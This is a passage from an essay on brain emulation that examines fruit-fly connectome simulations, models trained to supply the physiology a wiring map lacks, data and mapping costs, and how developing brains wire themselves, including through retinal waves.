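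They suggest, as a rule of thumb from these tests, that a pathway works if it supplies about 2% or more of its target's input synapses. No pathway that supplied 0.03% or less worked. The exact boundary depends on the constants in Shiu's model, and the tests included few pathways between those two values.

The count of seven passes is also slightly generous, because two of them are steering pathways that turn the simulated fly the wrong way. In a living fly, these pathways cause a turn towards the side where they are active. The preset criterion only required more leg activity on that side, but in the simulated body more activity produces longer strides, which turn the fly the other way. If the criterion had been the direction of the turn, five pathways would have passed.

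The recipe did not transfer perfectly to the newer map, either. In Shiu's model, sugar neurons firing 100 times a second reliably activated MN9. In the new model, 100 was not enough but 200 was, possibly because the software used for the newer map detects fewer synapses. For one class of neuron in the fly's learning centre, the newer map has only about a fifth as many outgoing synapses as an earlier map.

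### The odour code

The network differed most from a living fly in how it represented smells. The fly's learning centre, the mushroom body, contains about 4,500 neurons called Kenyon cells. An odour normally activates 5 to 10% of them, so different odours can activate mostly different cells. In the untuned model, each of two test odours activated 68% of the cells, and 90% of the most active cells were the same for both. After an initial burst of input, 67% of the cells stayed active with no odour.

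Minnick and colleagues traced the problem to a loop in the antennal lobe, where the brain first processes smells. The model treats 105 of the lobe's neurons as exciting their neighbours at full strength. In a living fly, much of this excitation passes through electrical synapses, and inhibition outweighs excitation between the lobe's odour channels. Cutting these neurons' output to 15% reduced the share of active Kenyon cells to about 6% and made the two odours much easier to tell apart.

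A wrongly predicted transmitter also contributed. The prediction software had classed a pair of cells called APL as excitatory, but they normally inhibit the Kenyon cells and keep the code sparse. Correcting this reduced activity only from 68% to 42%, so the loop was the larger problem.

One adjustment to one class of synapse is a small repair for a network this size. But Minnick and colleagues could tell the code was too dense only because other researchers had measured Kenyon cells in living flies. They also used those measurements to choose the 15%. This is a difficulty for Cannon's view that a good enough scan can replace understanding, because although the scan ran, noticing and correcting the fault took knowledge of fly biology. Nobody has comparable measurements for most circuits in the human brain.

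### A network in a simulated body

Minnick and colleagues then placed the network in NeuroMechFly, an existing physics simulation of a fly's body, and ran 20 simulated flies through each of nine walled arenas, which had 32 sources of odour in total.

| Network | Average sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired control | 5.80 (18%) |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 (11%) |
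| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

In the rewired control, every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections, and the sign and synapse count of each outgoing connection. Only the identities of its partners changed. Each rewired fly reached at most 11 sources, while each fly with the measured wiring reached at least 27.

The gap is large, but much of the navigation came from rules that people wrote:

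| Part of the simulated fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections and synapse counts | A scan of one female fly |
| Excitation and inhibition | Predictions from the scan's images |
| Neuron constants | Shiu's model, the same for every neuron |
| Stepping movements | A controller built into the body model |
| Steering by odour | A hand-written rule, scaled by the network's output |
| Steering away from walls | A hand-written rule that uses the simulated eyes and one pair of neurons |

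For steering, a program outside the network compares the odour on the left and right. It then shortens the strides on the side with the stronger smell, which turns the fly towards it, by multiplying them by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

Here |e| is the size of the left–right odour difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The network supplies only v, the balance between the mushroom-body neurons that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. With the measured wiring, v averaged 1.41, which shortens the strides to 30% of normal, the program's minimum, at the largest odour difference. In the rewired control, v was 0.11, so the strides stayed at 91% of normal and the fly barely turned.

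In a further experiment, Minnick and colleagues replaced the 4,608 neurons of the mushroom body with a constant, setting v to 1.44. In an arena with three sources, the fly then found all three in all 20 runs. With the same constant, rewired flies found an average of 2.55. The measured wiring is therefore necessary for producing a strong approach signal from a smell, but it does not determine which way the fly turns, as Minnick and colleagues acknowledge.

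They had also calibrated the scale of v on the measured network and used the same scale for the rewired ones. Rewired flies did well once v was high, so a separate calibration might have narrowed the gap between 95% and 18%. Some gap might have remained, because a rewired network could easily produce a signal with the wrong sign.

Other results depend less on the odour rule. When Minnick and colleagues recorded a fly's leg commands and replayed them from a starting position rotated by 30 degrees, the fly reached only 2% of the sources, compared with 94% from the same position with its senses on. The fly was therefore responding to its surroundings rather than following a fixed routine that happened to suit the arena.

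Experiments that damaged the network are relevant to Kurzweil's claim that self-organised systems are less brittle than ordinary programs. After a random fifth of the neurons were removed, the fly could still find 2.5 of 3 sources on average. Removing the 1% of neurons with the most synapses almost stopped its legs from moving. The network tolerates scattered damage well but depends heavily on a few cells.

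Finally, Minnick and colleagues let some of the mushroom body's synapses weaken when a reinforcement signal arrived, as dopamine weakens them in living flies. After training, none of 20 simulated flies reached an odour source that all of them had found before. But in the untuned network, the same thing happened when the flies received the reinforcement with no odour present. The Kenyon cells were active all the time, so the punishment wasn't tied to the smell. After the researchers scaled down the excitatory loop, only flies that smelled the odour during reinforcement learned to avoid it. The program still supplied the reinforcement signal, and the researchers chose the learning rule and the synapses it could change.

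### How much of walking depends on the wiring

Minnick's fly used a ready-made stepping controller, so its walk reveals little about the wiring of the nerve cord. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, tested the nerve cord directly. They simulated the leg circuits from two male flies, each with about 10,000 neurons, and stimulated only a pair of neurons that start forward walking. For each fly, they compared the real circuit with 30 rewired ones, some of which kept much of its structure, such as the number of connections between the circuits for different legs. They ran the same search for the best values of three overall settings on every network, real or rewired.

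Walking needs a rhythm, and it needs opposing muscles to take turns. Rhythm proved easy to produce. Nine of the rewired networks for one fly, and 14 for the other, were at least as rhythmic as the real circuit. To measure whether opposing muscles alternated, Guan and colleagues used the score

S = average of −(correlation between the activity of opposing muscles)

over 20 pairs of muscle groups, counting a pair as zero if either side was nearly inactive. S is positive when the muscles take turns and negative when they contract together. The real circuits scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired ones reached only 0.14 and 0.08.

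A pattern that the physiologist Charles Sherrington described over a century ago explains this result. Neurons that excite one muscle tend to inhibit its opponent, usually through an intermediate cell. Both real circuits had this pattern, and none of the rewired ones did. To test whether it mattered, Guan and colleagues swapped inputs between opposing muscle groups, and S fell below zero. When they instead shuffled inputs within the same muscle group, the circuits kept 81 to 96% of their score.

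This result helps in interpreting other models. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) found a small circuit that generates a walking rhythm in simulations. Guan and colleagues accept that the real fly may use this circuit. But they argue that many other networks can also produce a rhythm, so a rhythm is not good evidence that a model has captured what is special about a fly's wiring.

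The evidence on coordination is stronger, but it comes from a model with no body or sensory feedback. The effect was smaller in the second fly, and it depends on assuming that the transmitter glutamate inhibits the neurons it reaches. In earlier simulations that treated glutamate as excitatory, the real circuit had no advantage over one kind of rewired control.

### The digital sphinx

In March 2026, a team at the University of Washington showed that realistic movement can prove little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) linked the worm's 302-neuron connectome to the body of a fly. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, to train it to imitate recordings of walking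 flies.

The result walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a worm has neurons. All the learning happened in the added network, which needed only some varied activity as input. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have done the same job as the worm's brain, though they did not run that comparison.

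In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's connectome as the structure of a controller and trained it by reinforcement learning to move a simulated body. A fly's brain is a more natural choice for this than a worm's, but the result raises a similar question. Successful walking cannot by itself show what the brain contributed, because the training could have made up for wiring that did not suit the task.

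Behaviour in a simulated body is better evidence when nobody has trained the parts between the brain and the body, and when rewired versions of the brain fail under the same conditions. Minnick's fly meets both conditions, although a hand-written rule did most of the steering. Interventions such as silencing neurons can reveal more than behaviour alone, because many different brains could produce a realistic walk, but far fewer would also stop walking when exactly the predicted neurons are silenced.

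### Eon Systems' virtual fly

The San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross presented the fly as an uploaded brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body.

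Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. It describes the project as an integration of existing models: Shiu's model of the brain, another team's model of the visual system, and the NeuroMechFly body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes information from the body to the brain and back. Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.

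The path from certain sensory neurons to certain output neurons came from the measured wiring. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae, and the brain model then activates neurons that trigger cleaning. Shiu's model could already do this without a body.

People supplied most of what the video shows. They decided how strongly dust should stimulate the touch neurons and how far a steering neuron's activity should turn the fly. Eon describes such settings as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand". The leg movements came from controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies. The visual system was running, but Eon calls its effect "decorative" because it hardly influenced the behaviour.

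Eon compares its few output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let someone predict where a car will go without simulating its engine. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the nerve cord is a large part of the fly's engine, and it is where Guan and colleagues found the best evidence that a fly's specific wiring matters for walking. Eon's fly has the trained controllers in place of a nerve cord.

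The company also claimed, in an announcement quoted by Human Progress, that the brain model had predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Троицкий вариант did not find that figure in Shiu's paper. The 95% may come from the 101 correct predictions out of 106, but those only concern whether a fly lifts one segment of its proboscis.

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in the same way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying that it was fair to call the fly less than a full copy and that he would prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". By mid-October 2026, according to Троицкий вариант, Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the combined system, so outsiders could not check how much the real wiring contributed.

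The virtual fly also does not meet Zanichelli, Shiu and colleagues' standard for a minimal brain emulation, because each of its neurons has only one compartment and it lacks full plasticity and interacting neuromodulators.

### Doom, Mario and the male fly

On 3 September 2026, researchers from Janelia, Google and other institutions published the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. It has 166,700 neurons, and *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) puts the number of synaptic connections at roughly 125 million. Anyone can download it, and within days programmers had connected it to Doom, Super Mario 64, Minecraft and other games.

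In the Doom version, according to a developer quoted by Gizmodo, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the program translates activity elsewhere in the network into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as punishment. The connections between neurons come from a real fly, but the developer chose which neurons receive the picture and which count as pressing a button, because flies did not evolve neurons for either task.

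In the Mario version, the character jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. Many other networks could easily produce this much activity. A fair test would connect a rewired version of the fly network to the same controls and compare its score with the original's.

Some researchers have begun to make such comparisons on other tasks. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a preprint in which networks with the male fly's wiring did better than rewired ones on two artificial cognitive tasks, and another study that found no consistent advantage in sorting data into short codes.

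## Can learning from data fill in what the wiring diagram leaves out?

Shiu's team gave every neuron in their model of the fly's brain the same threshold, because nobody had measured the real ones. Researchers could instead keep the measured connections, treat everything else as adjustable, and train the model until it performs the animal's task or matches recordings of the animal's neurons. This applies Kurzweil's self-organisation reply to emulation itself, since people would supply the wiring and a learning procedure but would not have to specify each cell's physiology.

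Training often finds parameter values that work, but an emulation needs values that also reproduce the animal's internal dynamics. These can be hard to distinguish from values that only work on the training data.

### What a connectome omits

*Connectomes*, a review of what wiring maps offer neuroscience, describes a simulation built on one as a twin of the wiring and not of the living brain, because it runs under assumed dynamics in a single state. Modellers have to assume or estimate at least the following:

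| Missing property | What it affects | Data that could help to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Excitability | How much input a neuron needs before it responds, and how fast it responds | Recordings of that neuron or of others of its type |
| Sign and strength of a synapse | Whether a signal excites or inhibits the next cell, and by how much | Stimulating one cell while recording the other |
| Dendritic processing | How inputs on the same branch combine | Recordings from inside single cells |
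| Electrical synapses | Current that passes directly between cells | Stimulation, or labels for the proteins that form them |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | How the same circuit behaves in different states, such as hunger or sleep | Recordings in many states, with sensors for the chemicals |
| Glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) | Neural activity, over several timescales | Recordings of glia alongside neurons |
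| Plasticity rules and rates | What the brain learns, and how quickly | Measurements before, during and after learning |

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopes show the shapes of cells in great detail but very little of their chemistry. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, preserves more of this chemical information because researchers can label particular proteins. But they still have to learn how to infer a threshold or a synaptic strength from a given mix of proteins.

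Training is also limited to adjusting quantities that appear in the model's equations. If a model leaves out neuropeptides, training cannot add them, although it may change the synapses to compensate.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi's team used light to activate neurons in the head of the worm *C. elegans* and recorded how other neurons responded. Across the 23,433 pairs of neurons they measured, signals often spread differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 pairings of a peptide with a receptor. Some peptides act within seconds, so modellers can't treat them all as a slow background influence. A model that lets neurons affect each other only where the wiring diagram shows a synapse would still lack some of the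 worm's signalling routes, however much it was trained.

### Training a fly's visual system

The best evidence that learning can supply missing physiology comes from the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modelled 45,669 of its neurons, belonging to 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. As in Shiu's model, the strength of a connection depended on its sign and its number of synapses. But Shiu's model used the same strength for every synapse, whereas here training set a separate value for each pair of connected cell types, as well as a time constant and a resting voltage for each type. Training had to find 734 numbers in all, compared with well over a million if the wiring had been unknown.

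They trained the network to estimate movement in video clips:

1. Show a clip to the model's light-sensitive cells and let the activity spread through the network.
2. Pass the activity at each moment to a decoder, a small artificial network that estimates how each part of the image is moving.
3. Compare the estimate with the true movement.
4. Use backpropagation to adjust the 734 numbers and the decoder, and repeat.

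Detecting motion requires comparing an image with an earlier one. The decoder received only one moment's activity at a time, so the model of the fly's neurons had to make the comparison.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model without using recordings of real neurons, then compared the ten that did best with 26 earlier studies of living flies. The models correctly predicted whether a cell responds more strongly to light getting brighter or darker for all 32 cell types in which experimenters had established the answer. They also identified the fly's two well-known families of motion detectors, T4 and T5, and correctly predicted that the cells feeding into them do not detect motion.

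Some of these successes did not depend on learning. When Lappalainen and colleagues gave the network random physiological parameters, it still predicted accurately whether cells prefer brightening or darkening, so the measured wiring and the known signs of the synapses were apparently enough. But the random version was poor at predicting which cells respond to motion and in which direction, so training supplied something the map lacked. Detailed wiring was also necessary. Networks trained on the same task predicted real activity poorly when they had only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells.

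The visual system is a favourable case. Its circuits repeat across the eye in a regular grid, which is why so few numbers could describe so many neurons. Many of its cells are small and do not spike, so a simple neuron model suits them. Researchers also knew beforehand that the circuit computes motion, which gave them a clear training task. Nobody could write down an equally clear task for most of the human cortex.

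The networks were not especially good at the task either. Liu (2026) recalculated their errors in a November 2026 preprint, *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, and found a typical error of 5.25, only about 9% lower than the 5.77 for a program that always reports no movement. In one way, this makes the predictions about individual neurons more impressive, since modest learning was enough to produce them. But Liu also found that two groups among the 50 versions differed in which direction of motion T4c, a type of motion detector, responded to most strongly. The groups' average errors were 5.297 and 5.316, so performance on the task could not show which group resembled the fly.

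### Why the same wiring allows different dynamics

Different physiological parameters can produce the same activity. Suppose one leaky integrate-and-fire neuron fires when its voltage rises by 7 millivolts. Another needs a rise of 14 millivolts, but each of its synapses has twice the effect. If both return to their resting voltage after a spike, they will fire at the same times in response to the same input. If a neuromodulator then lowers both thresholds by 3 millivolts, the first falls by 43% and the second by 21%, so the two cells will start to behave differently.

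Neuroscientists call this property degeneracy. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), degeneracy makes a network hard to control, because neurons that behave alike on their own can respond very differently to the same disturbance. It is also a problem for emulation, because a model that matches a brain's ordinary activity with the wrong parameters might respond wrongly to a drug, an injury or a night without sleep.

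Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem with pairs of artificial networks. The "teacher" represented a brain whose wiring had been mapped. The "student" had the same connections but different neuronal and synaptic properties, and it learned to reproduce the teacher's activity. They found that the student's dynamics often differed from the teacher's even when it shared the teacher's connectome and performed the same task.

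According to the abstract of a talk for the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity and make the student's activity agree with the teacher's. The theory can also identify which neurons are most useful to record. This is encouraging, because nobody can yet record every neuron in any brain. But the student had a perfect map and the right kind of equations, and a model of a real brain has neither. If the real brain uses neuropeptides and the model doesn't include them, matching a few neurons might not make the rest match.

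Degeneracy is harmless, and even useful, if the goal is only human-level performance, because any parameters that work will do. Emulating a generic human brain requires parameters that some healthy person could have. Copying a particular person is harder still. Lappalainen's method gives every synapse between the same two cell types the same strength, which would erase any memory that depends on differences among those synapses. A modeller would need to estimate the strength of each synapse individually, from its appearance in a scan or from recordings of that person's brain.

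### Three ways to tune a model

A rewired control network also needs physiological parameters, and how researchers choose them can determine the result of the comparison. Shiu's team tuned synaptic strength on the measured network and used the same value in the shuffled networks, some of which might have responded at a different strength.

Liu compared three ways of choosing the parameters in a model of the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre. The model had to learn whether each of 60 odours meant reward or punishment, and its score was the share of odours it still classified correctly at the end. Random guessing would score 0.5. The control shuffled the output connections of the Kenyon cells, which represent the odours.

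| How the parameters are chosen | What the comparison tests | Score of real wiring minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Tune until the real wiring works, then reuse the values for the shuffle | Whether parameters that suit one wiring also suit another | +0.091 |
| Tune each wiring separately | Which wiring can do better at its best | +0.093 |
| Tune each separately, but allow only physiology that fits independent data | Which wiring does better under realistic conditions | −0.092 |

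Reusing the values can make the real wiring look better even if wiring has no effect. When researchers keep only the parameter sets that give the real network a good score, some of those scores will be good by luck, and the control does not share all of that luck. Liu shows that, under simple statistical assumptions, the average false advantage is

σ(1 − ρ)λ

Here σ measures how widely the scores vary, ρ is the correlation between the scores of the two wirings, and λ grows as the standard becomes stricter. If σ is 0.1, ρ is 0.5 and only the best tenth of parameter sets pass, then λ is about 1.75 and the false advantage is about 0.09.

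To measure the effect, Liu compared pairs of shuffled networks and labelled one of each pair "real". In the mushroom body, the false advantage was only about 0.016, too small to explain the result. Tuning each wiring separately removes this bias, yet the real wiring still had an advantage of 0.09, so the reversal must have another cause.

Liu traced it to the α′β′ subtype of Kenyon cell. These cells make up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells, and experiments suggest they are the most excitable kind, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the cells that respond to an odour. But the model with the real wiring learns worse as their share of the responding cells rises, while the shuffled networks hardly change, because the shuffle mixes the outputs of the subtypes. Tuning the model with the real wiring until it learns will therefore tend to make the α′β′ cells unrealistically quiet.

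Imaging of living flies gives a more exact figure. An average odour activates about 30% of α′β′ cells, 10% of αβ cells and 7% of γ cells. Given the connectome's cell counts, that is roughly 275, 177 and 174 cells, so α′β′ cells make up about 44% of the active cells. Liu ran the model with α′β′ shares between 34% and 50%. With the real wiring, it met the standard for learning in just 1 of 120 parameter sets, and its memory of the odours was, on average, close to chance. The shuffled networks met the standard in 34% of sets.

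Living flies learn odours with this wiring, so the model's failure does not show that the wiring is bad for learning. Liu concludes that the model is inadequate. It may omit a form of inhibition that treats the subtypes differently, or it may misrepresent what the α′β′ cells' outputs do. Tuning had hidden the fault by finding unrealistic values that made the model work, so learning cannot be relied on to fill every gap in a connectome correctly.

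Liu repeated the analysis with new parameter sets and found the same reversal. But only 11 of the new sets were both realistic and able to learn with the real wiring, so the reversal is better established than its size.

Other conclusions about wiring held up. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning under all three methods, by 0.22 to 0.40. Liu also tested the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity marks the direction the fly is facing. The patch persisted in darkness in 42% of 400 parameter sets with the real wiring, and in none with fully rewired connections. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tried 32 new parameter sets in the small walking circuit that Pugliese's team had identified, and the circuit worked with all of them.

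However, the compass result depends on how much the training can adjust. Liu varied six overall settings. Liu notes that in another study, which trained a separate gain for every neuron, shuffled compass wiring could also hold a heading, although not as a patch of activity on a ring. Successful training is therefore weaker evidence about the wiring when it can adjust more numbers.

Jin and colleagues gave every neuron in their walking fly its own trainable settings, to stand for unmeasured properties such as excitability and gain. They trained rewired networks the same way, which makes the comparison fairer than reusing settings tuned on the real connectome. On the sharpest turns, the average angle error was 8.3 degrees with the real wiring and 13.6 with the rewired version. This suggests that the wiring is a useful starting structure for learning to walk, but it does not show that the trained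 settings resemble those of a fly. The model treats glutamate as excitatory, for example, whereas Guan's team got their coordination result by treating it as inhibitory. If Guan's team are right, Jin's training produced good walking from a network in which many synapses had the wrong sign.

### Models fitted to recordings

A task constrains only what a network achieves, but recordings also constrain how its neurons behave. Researchers often use calcium imaging, which makes neurons glow when they are active. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Simeon's team pooled calcium recordings from 284 worms and trained several kinds of artificial network to predict the next moment's activity. The predictions were reasonably accurate for up to about 20 seconds. This is a useful start, but calcium signals change slowly, so predicting a few seconds ahead is easier than it sounds. The networks also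 did not model what the worms were sensing or doing.

Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network to predict the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex from what the animal saw. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* used this approach to compare neurons' responses with their connections. Across thousands of pairs, neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected, and this held across layers and visual areas. If similar rules hold elsewhere, researchers could predict some of what a neuron does from its wiring, or some of the wiring from recordings.

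However well they predict, networks like these are simulations and not emulations, because their connections need not match the brain's.

Larval zebrafish offer a better chance to combine the two kinds of data. They have about 100,000 neurons, and recordings already cover around 80% of the brain. A recent benchmark tests how well models predict a fish's future brain activity from its past activity, with the wiring diagram as a further input. If a model predicts no better with the diagram than without it, either the model is using the diagram badly or the diagram lacks something important. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that models constrained by zebrafish wiring have accurately predicted activity in a circuit that controls eye position.

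Recording alone may still leave the parameters uncertain. Two neurons that fire together might excite each other, or a third neuron might be driving both. To separate these cases, experimenters can stimulate one neuron and see what the other does. A map of such causal influences is called an effectome. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the wiring to decide which neurons to stimulate, then estimating their effects with a method that is reliable even when unrecorded neurons affect the results. In its model of the fly's brain, the dynamics divide into many small circuits that have little effect on one another. If living flies work the same way, which still needs testing, experimenters could measure the brain one piece at a time.

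Plasticity is probably the hardest gap to fill from recordings. An electron microscope can image a synapse only once, because the tissue has to be dead, and activity recordings usually last minutes or hours. A model fitted to an hour of activity might behave correctly for an hour and then form the wrong memories, or none, because training would not have penalised errors that appear only later.

### Is data the main bottleneck?

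*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, claims that the main barrier to better models is the amount and quality of experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms". The claim is convincing for small animals, whose brains need little computing power to model. Recordings from the worm cover only about half of its neurons, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Calcium imaging typically captures between 1 and 30 frames a second, too few to follow individual spikes in many types of neuron. Very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same animal.

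For mammals, the claim is less complete, because limits on memory and communication would hold back models of that size as well.

Liu's mushroom-body model turned out to have the wrong equations once imaging supplied the number it had been missing. Better experiments may reveal what the model lacks, but somebody will still have to use that discovery to build a better one. The kind of data also matters. A longer recording of spontaneous activity might add little, while a short experiment that stimulates the right neurons could rule out most of the wrong models.

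The summary is partly an appeal to funders and lists projects by price, so its emphasis on buying more data is unsurprising. It gives good evidence that data is scarce, but less evidence about how much a given amount of data would improve a model. It includes this among the questions that a project on small animals should answer.

Neural recording is improving, but recording a whole human brain is still a long way off. The summary estimates that data collection capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. The full report's figure for neural recording, about a hundredfold since 2008, implies roughly fifteenfold per decade. Experimenters can now record about a million neurons in a mouse. If the number recorded grew at either of these rates, it would reach all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain in 16 to 26 years, and the number in a human brain in 42 to 71 years. Even these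 estimates may be optimistic, because light scatters in deep tissue and surgeons cannot fill a healthy person's brain with probes.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose a different route for large brains. Researchers would first measure wiring, chemistry and activity in the same small animals, and train models to predict a neuron's function from its structure and molecules. They would then apply those models to a scan of a mammal's brain, where they cannot record every cell. This approach would make learning from data central to human brain emulation. It would require the learned rules to hold in species with very different neurons, so researchers would have to check them against living human tissue.

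### Mapping a mouse and a human

The route also needs a map of the mammal's brain, and current maps cover only tiny parts of a mammal brain. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, the summary of their report, and Schons's essay for Asimov Press.

| Brain | Synapse-level map so far | Estimated cost of a complete map |
|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, with correction under way | About $10 million, at $100 a neuron |
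| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | From $100 million to over $20 billion |
| Human | About 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, around a millionth of the brain | About $100 billion, if costs fall to roughly $1 a neuron |

The human sample also shows how much work remains after the imaging. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, but people had fully corrected the tracing of only 104 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report. Researchers are now working on volumes of 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the mouse brain.

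Cost estimates for a complete map of the mouse brain differ by a factor of up to 200, mainly because they assume different costs for correcting errors. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, that human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough. His estimate relies on three advances: expansion microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a Google program that traces neurons and corrects errors.

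Schons's figure is possible but looks optimistic. PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns an hour, according to his essay. A mouse brain is around 440 cubic millimetres, so proofreading one at that rate would take about 6.5 million hours. Many copies of PATHFINDER could run at once, but the project would still need all three techniques to work together on a scale that nobody has attempted.

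Costs per neuron can also be misleading. The summary forecasts a fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, but a mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain and is 10,000 times larger, so each neuron comes with about 20 times as much tissue to image and trace. Storing the images adds to the expense. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole mouse brain would take up about 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and those of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 times as much. Compression could reduce this by a factor of up to 128.

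According to the summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade, at a project cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons expects the first human brain emulation to take longer, probably a few decades. That is well after Kurzweil's date of around 2030, and it assumes much more investment in the field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

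## Can a brain-like network grow from a short set of rules?

Scanning and recording both require an existing brain. Someone who wanted to emulate a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, could instead try writing a developmental program, a short set of rules from which a network grows its own neurons and connections. The genome's small size suggests that such a program is possible in principle. Biologists know a fair amount about how the natural version works, and programmers have been trying to write artificial ones for decades.

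### How a brain wires itself

Growing axons are guided partly by molecules in the surrounding tissue, which attract or repel the tip of each axon depending on the receptors it carries. For example, the concentration of proteins called ephrin-As changes gradually across the brain areas where axons from the retina end. Axons from different parts of the retina respond to these proteins more or less strongly, so they settle in different places and form a rough map, in which neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain. A few gradients can position a million axons this way, without separate instructions for each one.

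Brains also grow more connections than they keep. *Overproduction and elimination of retinal axons in the fetal rhesus monkey* (Rakic and Riley, 1983) reports more than twice as many axons in the optic nerve of a monkey fetus as in an adult's. The growth rules can therefore be imprecise, as long as a later process removes the connections that don't belong.

Activity partly determines which connections survive, even before the animal can see. While a newborn mouse's eyes are still closed, bursts of spikes sweep across its retinas. During one of these retinal waves, neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time and distant cells at different times. If synapses strengthen when cells fire together, axons from neighbouring cells will tend to end up next to each other, which sharpens the rough map.

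To test this, researchers disrupt the waves, often by using β2 knockout mice, which lack part of a receptor that normal waves depend on. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* (Leighton and Lohmann, 2016) reports that activity in these mice starts almost simultaneously in much larger groups of cells, instead of crossing the retina in a clear front. The mice still develop a visual map, but it is less precise. Inputs from the two eyes, which normally occupy separate territories, also fail to separate properly. *Mouse Mutants for the Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptor ß2 Subunit* reports that these inputs are still mixed in the thalamus eight days after birth and have separated into an abnormal pattern by day 14.

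Other mutant mice still have small waves, in which nearby cells fire together but distant cells are much less coordinated. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* reports that these mice have a normal map in the part of the midbrain that receives input from only one eye, but the inputs from their two eyes do not separate normally. A precise map therefore seems to need only local coordination, while separating the two eyes' inputs seems to need coordination across a whole retina.

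Some features of the visual system develop without visual experience. In *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity*, Tiriac, Bistrong and colleagues (2022) found that the mouse retina forms its normal map of cells sensitive to the direction of motion without visual experience. In β2 knockout mice, the cells selective for horizontal motion were missing, but those selective for vertical motion remained. The team tested and ruled out several possible reasons for the difference.

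Biologists still dispute whether the waves guide the wiring or merely keep cells active enough to develop. *Retinal waves are unlikely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* reports robust waves in the β2 mice that others had believed to have none. *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* argues that the waves do guide the wiring, but acknowledges that the drug evidence is messier than it first appeared. One drug that reliably prevents the eyes' inputs from separating, once thought to silence the whole retina, was later found to silence about half the cells and leave the rest firing out of step. Its effect could therefore come from the loss of activity or the loss of coordination. A programmer would need to give the waves the right pattern if they guide the wiring, but any activity would do if they only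 keep cells alive and growing.

### Vision in the auditory cortex

Bostrom cited rewired ferrets as evidence that the cortex learns by general rules. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains that surgeons damaged one of the retina's normal targets in newborn ferrets and cut the pathway that carries sound to the auditory part of the thalamus, a relay station for the senses. Axons from the retina then grew into that part of the thalamus, which went on to connect to the auditory cortex. Almost all of the new wiring therefore came from the ferret's own growth rules, not from surgeons attaching the eyes to the auditory cortex.

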